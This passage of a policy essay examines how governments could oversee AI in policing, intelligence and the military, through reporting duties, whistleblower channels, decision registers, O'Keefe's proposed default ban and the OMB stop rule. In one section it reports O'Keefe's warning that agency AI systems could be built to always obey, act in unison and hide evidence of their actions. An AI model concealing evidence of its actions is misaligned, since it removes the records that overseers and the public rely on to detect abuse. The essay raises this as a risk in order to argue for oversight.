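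The contract papers leave the same questions open. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February, allows the company to place engineers with combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The senators had this kind of staff in mind. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on those companies' classified work, which may include one.

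The senators' phrase "unlawful or unethical" covers two different kinds of report. A committee can check whether the Pentagon broke a law, but if companies must also report unethical uses, each will apply its own ethics. Yet limiting the duty to unlawful uses would leave a large gap. In a separate letter that month, Senator Ron Wyden asked Anthropic and three competitors whether they let government customers use AI to analyse commercial data such as people's locations and web browsing. Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* that Wyden accepted that some of these practices may be legal. Congress could close the gap by listing uses that a supplier must report whether or not they are lawful, such as bulk searches of purchased data about Americans. The company would only need to recognise the use, and Congress could decide whether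 to allow it.

### What an engineer may lawfully disclose

A cleared engineer who sees something wrong can't simply tell her chief executive. Under US rules, a person may receive classified information only if they have the right clearance, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need the information for their work. If she described a secret search to an uncleared boss, she could lose her clearance and face prosecution. She could speak to a cleared manager whose job includes handling such problems. A company could also agree in advance with the government on an unclassified way to report that an employee has raised a concern, so that its leaders at least know to ask.

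Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code protects employees of defence contractors from dismissal and other reprisals for certain reports made outside the company. The employee must reasonably believe she is reporting a violation of law or an abuse of authority related to a defence contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The law protects reports to a member of Congress, committee staff, an inspector general, GAO, law enforcement or the officials who manage the contract, but not to a journalist. It doesn't declassify anything, so an employee reporting classified material must use a secure channel and a recipient authorised to see it.

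Two gaps in the law matter for AI. Congress wrote it largely with fraud and waste in mind, and lawyers could dispute whether an illegal search of Americans is "related to" the contract that supplied the model. They could also dispute whether the law covers "other transactions" such as Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon.

The rules are tighter for intelligence work, which section 4701 excludes. A separate law has protected intelligence contractors' employees since 2018, but it covers reports to fewer recipients, mainly agency heads, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. The president is responsible for enforcing it, so employees generally can't sue over retaliation. A serious complaint about secret work usually reaches Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send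 it to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that an inspector general had found credible, and Congress received it only after a public fight.

Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor at the National Security Agency, went to journalists in 2013. The government charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia ever since. His disclosures led to the privacy board's report on the bulk collection of phone records and to the law that ended that collection. They had this effect because public bodies acted on them.

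All these laws protect employees. They do nothing to stop an agency from giving the company's next contract to someone else.

### A register of decisions

Rosenbacke and colleagues want organisations to keep a register of consequential decisions involving advanced AI. Each entry would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the full entry and the public would see a summary. The register would extend to military and intelligence programmes, where officials could classify an entry's contents but not its existence. Each AI agent would also need an entry with a named owner, a purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

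A register would help with the list of names, because the abuse was in a decision that the model's logs did not record. Caputo's dossier would describe the police agency's system, whereas a register could show who chose 12 districts out of 60 and whether a colleague objected. The official might invent a respectable reason, but he would have to write it down before seeing the results, and investigators could compare it with his emails. If the Dutch tax authority had kept such a register, it would have contained Sandra Palmen's warning and the name of whoever overrode her.

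The proposal is too broad in places. For example, it would have companies keep a record "for every decision a frontier system touches". On a platform as busy as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, that would produce a huge number of entries that nobody had thought about. A better rule would require an entry when an agency starts using the system for a new purpose, connects a database, changes whom it searches or removes a human check, and would leave ordinary prompts to the logs.

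Publishing the existence of every entry could also reveal a new programme to an enemy. The government could keep most of the benefit by publishing a yearly total and giving the full list to cleared committee members.

Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper supports the proposal mainly with analogies, from football referees to bank supervisors, and accepts that these don't show it would work for AI. It also recognises that a register gives the public only an explanation, and that "the name is decoration" if no body can act on an entry.

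They also want governments to ask every AI supplier three questions before buying. The first is who inside the company can stop a system and who answers for approving it. The second is who outside the company checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree. The third is what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. A proper answer would include a named person, a date, a number, and a way to stop the system that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has.

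These are reasonable questions to ask a developer, but the answers would reveal little about how the police choose suspects. To help with oversight of the agency, the contract should also state whether GAO can read the logs, whether engineers may answer an inspector general without the agency's consent, and whether any term stops the company from informing Congress. An agency has little reason to ask questions that would make the agency itself easier to investigate. The paper suggests that legislatures attach its questions to the money they approve, and the same method would work for these.

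### Companies as informants

A duty to report misuse would make a company an informant on its customer. Agencies might respond by keeping engineers away from their work or telling them less about the model's mistakes, which would make those mistakes harder to fix. Commanders also need to speak freely in front of the technicians who support them.

People usually object to informants because they expose private citizens to the power of the state, but here the customer is the state, which already owes its overseers an account of what it does. GAO and the inspectors general have a legal right to many of the same records whether or not the supplier reports anything. The reporting duty should apply only to government customers, not to private users such as a nurse who writes a clumsy prompt.

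Excessive reporting is a more serious danger. American banks, casinos and other businesses that handle money must report suspicious transactions. They file more than four million reports a year, partly because they can be punished for missing a suspicious transaction but rarely for reporting an innocent one. A similar rule for AI could overwhelm an inspector general's small staff with false alarms. A better rule would require a company to report only when it has credible evidence of a use on Congress's list, and to send the facts to one named oversight body. The company would not have to search its customer's prompts, and it would have no say in what the oversight body decides.

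### Suppliers who stay silent

Agencies might buy from companies that promise not to report them. There is good evidence that the Pentagon prefers compliant suppliers. After Pete Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" in a January memo, the department forced AI companies to renegotiate their contracts, according to a letter from Sen. Warren's office.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported from the contract papers that the Pentagon also wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft clause that it rejected and that the final contract omits. A government lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then retracted this hours later. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause, so it is unlikely to pay extra for a supplier that might take concerns to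 Congress.

Rosenbacke and colleagues hope buyers will reward companies with good answers, but concede that if buyers don't, the first company to act "pays for governance and gets nothing in return". A company's voluntary promise to report misuse would probably last only while its model was hard to replace.

Congress could remove much of this disadvantage by putting the same reporting duty on every supplier and cancelling any contract term that forbids a report. The duty would have to cover cloud companies and contractors such as Palantir, which may see more than the developer does. But an agency could still favour a supplier that avoids learning how its product is used, or download an open-weight model and have no supplier that could report it. The agency therefore has to keep records, and inspectors have to read them without waiting for a supplier to report a problem.

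## Should deployment wait until a capable overseer exists?

For many government uses of AI, no outside inspector could do this today. Either the agency doesn't keep the records, or nobody outside it has the right, the clearances and the skills to read them. The agency can start anyway and hope that oversight catches up, or it can wait. The case for waiting rests on three claims:

1. Some uses of AI can do grave harm that is hard to detect or undo.
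2. Only a capable overseer, one with authority, expertise and access, can reliably find and correct the harm.
3. Where no such body exists, assurances from the agency or the developer are not an adequate substitute.

If all three are true, the argument goes, agencies should not begin those uses until somebody can oversee them.

### Which uses the argument covers

The first claim is true of some uses and plainly false of others.

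| Use | Would the people harmed know? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Does the argument cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police agency's list of names | They would learn of an investigation, but not why the system picked them | Partly | Yes |
| Searching purchased records for protesters | Almost never | Rarely; officials have already seen the names | Yes |
| Choosing targets in a war | Survivors would know of the strike, but not of the model's part in it | No | Yes, but waiting can also cost lives |
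| Cutting off benefits | They would know the decision, but perhaps not its cause | The money, yes; the hardship, often not | Yes, if one system decides thousands of cases |
| Planning fuel-efficient flights | Yes, quickly | Mostly | No |

The second claim depends on the word "reliably". Journalists and campaigners exposed the abuse of Pegasus and the faults in Horizon without official powers, but they needed an infected phone, a source or years of persistence. Capable overseers can fail too. Australia's Ombudsman had strong powers and still left open whether Robodebt was legal. Waiting for an overseer therefore doesn't guarantee that abuse will be caught, but it improves the odds, possibly by a lot. If somebody had been able to turn Terry Carney's ruling of March 2017 into a general order, Robodebt would have ended about 32 months sooner.

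The third claim has good support. When GAO asked about ten Pentagon projects, three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor the system's outputs. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. An agency and a developer together could tell us more than either could alone, but both usually want the deployment to go ahead.

Even so, the conclusion follows from these claims only if the harm an unsupervised system is likely to do outweighs the good that people lose by waiting. That is easy to believe of a system used to find protesters, but much harder to believe of software that shoots down incoming missiles, where a delay could kill people and a failure would be obvious.

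### O'Keefe's default ban

O'Keefe has developed the idea furthest. He proposes that Congress list "Protected Use Cases", the government functions where AI is most open to abuse, and ban AI from them unless a statute allows it. His examples include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and military deployments inside the United States. The list is not complete, but it doesn't mention overseas targeting, so the scheme might not cover one of the two uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over.

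An agency that wanted an exception would send Congress a detailed proposal and negotiate over it. Congress would then pass an ordinary law approving that one system, and the ban would remain for all others. The law could set an expiry date, let the deployment grow in stages, and cancel the approval if the agency broke a condition. It could also let the agency fix security holes without asking again, but forbid it to adapt the system for a riskier purpose. Congress might, for example, approve the police agency's system only if it searched applications from every district and recorded each name that anyone deleted.

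O'Keefe would exempt testing and development, and fund them generously so that suppliers take part even though Congress may refuse the finished product. He would probably also exempt "narrow" AI, which does one limited task, because it is unlikely to replace enough civil servants to be destabilising. He acknowledges that narrow systems carry serious risks. The Dutch tax authority's risk model was narrow, and so is most face recognition, so his scheme would do little about discrimination by such systems.

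Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. The comparison is not very encouraging, because prosecutors work for the president and appear never to have convicted anyone under that act. The threat might worry suppliers more than officials, since suppliers have to consider how the next administration will treat them.

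Congress could instead write general rules for government AI, and O'Keefe wants some of those too. But he thinks legislators can judge a particular system more easily than they can foresee every choice its designers will make. A model that always obeyed the law could still exploit gaps in it, so he wants Congress to consider a model's "character", much as senators consider a nominee's at a confirmation hearing. If a few systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who ran the department. Unlike a nominee, though, a model can change overnight if the agency rewrites its instructions, so the limits on later changes would be among the most important parts of any approval.

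### Staff who can refuse

O'Keefe would treat AI differently from other tools mainly because it may replace people who could refuse an unlawful order. He warns that, unless rules forbid it, an agency could build AI systems that always obey, act in unison and hide evidence of what they have done. One system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy, and could then do more damage than one corrupt official.

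The number of people involved can greatly affect whether anyone reports misconduct. Suppose the police agency needed 200 analysts to compile its list by hand, and managers told them all to leave out supporters of the governing party. If each analyst independently had a 2% chance of reporting this, the chance that nobody would is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 2%. If AI let the agency do the same work with five analysts, that chance would be about 90%. Real colleagues influence one another, so a large office could stay silent more often than this suggests, but managers would still run a greater risk of being reported with 200 analysts than with five.

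Critics can answer that people already do this work under the same weak oversight. FBI employees carried out the improper searches that the surveillance court criticised, and a privacy board without a quorum can't open an investigation into human analysts either. Internal objections don't always work either. Sandra Palmen warned the Dutch tax authority, and government lawyers warned about Robodebt, but both programmes carried on.

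Those warnings did leave documents that later investigators could use, and AI could remove that source of evidence as well as the chance that staff would refuse. This reply applies only where AI replaces staff. An analyst who uses a chatbot to summarise reports can still object to her orders. If outsiders can't check her work, that is a reason to fix oversight of the whole office rather than to delay the chatbot.

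### A stop rule that agencies apply to themselves

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, already requires US agencies to stop any "high-impact" use of AI that does not meet minimum standards. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The standards include testing and an impact assessment before deployment, monitoring afterwards, and human review for people who want to challenge a decision.

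The rule stayed in place after a change of president. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the Biden and Trump versions to the same decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics. When a commenter doubted that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could order agencies to stop using AI, the office replied that the AI in Government Act supported the order (OMB, 2024).

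But the memo lets agencies deploy AI without a capable overseer. The impact assessment's reviewer must not have worked on the system, but works inside the agency. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days. The memo excludes national security systems altogether and exempts intelligence agencies from these standards. It also gives members of the public no right to enforce the memo.

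Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what happened when the news site contacted 28 of them:

- The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses, and withdrew or retired four others.
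- The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified three tools between them as not high-impact, which freed those tools from the standards.
- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.
- The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security had published no update and did not respond.

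The stop rule evidently made some agencies act. The reclassified tools may also have been low-risk, since two were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. But an agency that decides for itself whether the rule applies can avoid it by reclassifying a tool. In August the federal personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that agencies vary widely in how many uses they call high-impact.

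Homeland Security's silence matters most because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by their faces. A partial government shutdown had disrupted the department for more than 50 days, which may explain some of the delay. But the app stayed in use while the public could not tell whether it met the standards.

The standards are also vague about personal data. GAO found that the budget office's guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges and did not clearly explain how agencies should audit systems that handle sensitive information (Collins (2026), in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). The police agency's list would depend on such information.

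### City councils and the United Nations

Some American cities come closer to O'Keefe's scheme. In 2016, Santa Clara County in California passed the first law requiring police to get approval from elected representatives before acquiring or using new surveillance technology. Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco are among the places that have since done the same. The police typically have to explain what the tool does, propose rules for its use and report on it each year. So legislators who aren't engineers can make such decisions, at least about cameras and licence plate readers.

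These laws also show how hard it is to choose the right scope. San Diego passed a broad law in 2022 and then had to give itself more time to review the tools it already used. In 2024 San Francisco voters loosened their law to let police try a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for it. A council's power also ends at the city's borders, and it can't tell a federal agency what to deploy.

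In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights, until adequate safeguards exist. She also called for a permanent ban on systems that cannot be used in line with human rights law. Her call covered more countries and more kinds of harm than O'Keefe's scheme, but it was not binding on any government. She also did not specify who would decide when the safeguards were adequate. If the agency using a system makes that decision, it could end the moratorium as soon as waiting becomes inconvenient.

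### Anthropic's test for government customers

A developer can consider oversight when selling to governments, and Anthropic says it does. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists what the company considers before loosening its rules for a government agency. One factor is the degree of "independent and democratic oversight" of the agency and its use of AI. The others are whether the model suits the task, the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and its safeguards against misuse and mistakes.

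Oversight is only one factor here, so an agency with a weak overseer might still qualify. Anthropic also makes the decision itself. The current version of its *Usage Policy* allows special terms if "in Anthropic's judgment" the contract's restrictions and the safeguards are adequate. It does not require outside oversight.

It is unclear how far Anthropic applied these criteria to the Pentagon. The published exceptions cover only models in a lower tier of the company's safety scheme and keep the bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations. Yet by January 2026 the policy for Claude Gov allowed offensive cyber operations. If Anthropic did consider oversight when it signed its Pentagon agreement in July 2025, it would have had to take into account that President Trump had dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and most of the privacy board six months earlier. It might reasonably have thought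 that Congress and the courts were enough, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

For domestic policing, Anthropic's standard terms are stricter than the argument for waiting would require. They forbid customers to use Claude to "make or suggest" decisions about whom to investigate, even if a judge reviews every name. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, citing Semafor, such limits have caused problems for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

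An agency that fails one seller's test can go to another seller. Rozenshtein notes that the administration has deployed xAI's Grok on classified Pentagon networks, despite Grok's record of biased and misleading answers. The government may also penalize sellers that set limits. Rozenshtein writes that before Anthropic, the government had used the Supply Chain Act against only one company, a Swiss firm with reported Russian ties. Contractors that rely on Anthropic's models for federal work now face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

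Sellers should still ask which body will oversee a proposed use and whether that body can read the logs. Asking takes little effort, and an agency that can't answer will learn that its oversight plans are incomplete.

### What waiting would cost

Pete Hegseth's argument that moving too slowly is the greater danger is strongest in war. Almost no parliamentary committee can examine a live military operation, so a strict rule that deployment must wait for a capable overseer would keep AI out of nearly all targeting, while China and Russia would be free to use it. If a targeting system hits the right building more often than tired officers do, more civilians would also die during the delay.

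O'Keefe can partly avoid this objection because his examples are domestic and he exempts testing, but anyone who extends the rule to overseas operations can't. For those operations, it would be more reasonable to require the Pentagon to keep full records and let cleared outsiders examine them soon afterwards, and to lose the system if it refuses. Congress could also restrict the use itself. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the 2027 defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Such a rule wouldn't have to wait for a new overseer, though someone would still have to check that commanders obeyed it.

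Outside war, the people who lose from a delay are often patients and claimants. The Department of Veterans Affairs' high-impact AI uses include help with reading colonoscopies and breast exams, and a missed tumour is as irreversible as a wrongful arrest. Officials usually get blamed when a system harms someone but not when they fail to deploy one, so a rule that lets them wait may lead them to wait too long.

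The list of covered uses should be short, and deployment should wait only for what the overseer lacks. The department's inspectors had authority and medical knowledge but no usage logs for the staff chat tools. It would have made sense to require those logs before launch, but much less sense to keep the tools out of hospitals until Congress created a new AI office.

Agencies can also start with the decisions that are least likely to hurt anyone. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified person to review most high-risk decisions about individuals, but lets customers skip this review when the decision is wholly favourable, such as granting a public benefit. A welfare agency could let software approve claims at once and have a person decide every refusal. The agency would lose some money on mistaken approvals, and it should not try to recover that money years later from people who claimed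 honestly.

### Gridlock as a veto

If Congress can't pass laws, a ban that only Congress can lift could last forever. O'Keefe replies that early Congresses set even troop numbers and daily rations, and that Congress still takes a close interest in major weapons purchases. He also thinks automating the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous. His examples show that Congress can make such decisions, but not that it would make them in time.

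Recent evidence on whether Congress can be a capable overseer is mixed. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* describes a defence bill that barely passed the House in July 2026 and then stalled in the Senate, and an administration that has denied Congress's power to limit it. But in November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They plan to oversee agencies' AI surveillance tools, among other things, and will be able to issue subpoenas from January. New laws are less certain because the president belongs to the other party, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

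With government divided in this way, it matters a great deal whether Congress must vote to allow something or to stop it. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill on exports of AI chips to China, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president could veto the resolution, and overriding him would take 67 senators if all voted, 11 more than the Democrats will have. Under O'Keefe's scheme, the president would need both chambers to agree, so either chamber could stop a deployment by doing nothing.

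The ban would give the president a strong reason to answer legislators' questions, but it would also let a majority block a useful system to win an unrelated demand. Congress would first have to enact the ban, and Trump could veto it. Its best chance might be to attach a narrower version to a spending bill that the president needs.

Opponents of a deployment could also block it by underfunding the overseer. If the law said that no targeting system may run unless GAO can audit it, a hostile committee could stop the system by cutting GAO's technical staff, without ever voting against the system itself. Congress could guard against this by funding the overseer for several years at a time and naming a second body that can step in.

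The same rule would also discourage a president from disabling an overseer. When Trump dismissed most of the privacy board, the surveillance programmes it reviews carried on. If new AI tools for those programmes had depended on a working board, he would have had a reason to fill the seats. He might have filled them with loyalists, so a quorum alone would not prove the board capable. Someone other than the agency or the president, perhaps GAO, would have to certify that the board had the staff and access to do its work.

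### Trials, expiry dates and emergencies

Most governments would probably choose something between a ban and unrestricted use. The US budget office exempts pilots from its minimum standards if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible. It doesn't set a maximum size or length. A pilot can reveal how often a system confuses two people with the same name, but it is less likely to reveal political abuse, because officials will avoid such abuse when they know others are watching.

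Trials also need to be clearly separated from real use. Otherwise, the police agency could run its system on live data, call it a test and pass the names to investigators. Congress could prevent this by allowing tests only on old or invented records, or by forbidding anyone to act on the results. A hospital trial needs different rules, since doctors can't learn whether a tool helps patients if they never act on its results.

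Expiry dates make an agency return and justify what it has been doing, but the activity can continue after the date passes. Section 702, the law behind the surveillance of foreigners' communications, expired in June 2026 after the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up a renewal, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Critics gained leverage to demand tighter rules. But existing court orders allow the collection to continue until 17 March 2027, and the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

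Senator Mark Warner now says the law can be renewed this year only as part of a larger bill. Reform groups oppose this because members of Congress would get no separate vote on requiring warrants. Congress might bundle AI approvals into the yearly defence bill in the same way. An approval for an AI system should therefore guarantee a separate vote on renewal. It should also state that use of the system ends on the expiry date, even if other orders are still in force.

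An emergency exception is reasonable if it is short. Britain's three-day limit for urgent surveillance is one model. San Francisco's original law let departments use an unapproved tool in an emergency for up to seven days, but required them to report to the city's legislators afterward. A national rule for AI could require agencies to notify a named oversight body immediately and to stop using the system after a week unless that body approved an extension.

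Governments may still ignore the deadline. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives a president 60 days to fight without approval from Congress, yet presidents of both parties have fought for longer, and in 2026 the Senate failed to pass a resolution challenging Trump's war powers in Iran. A short deadline is more likely to work if the agency's funding for the system ends on the same day. The agency should also keep full logs throughout the emergency for the later review.
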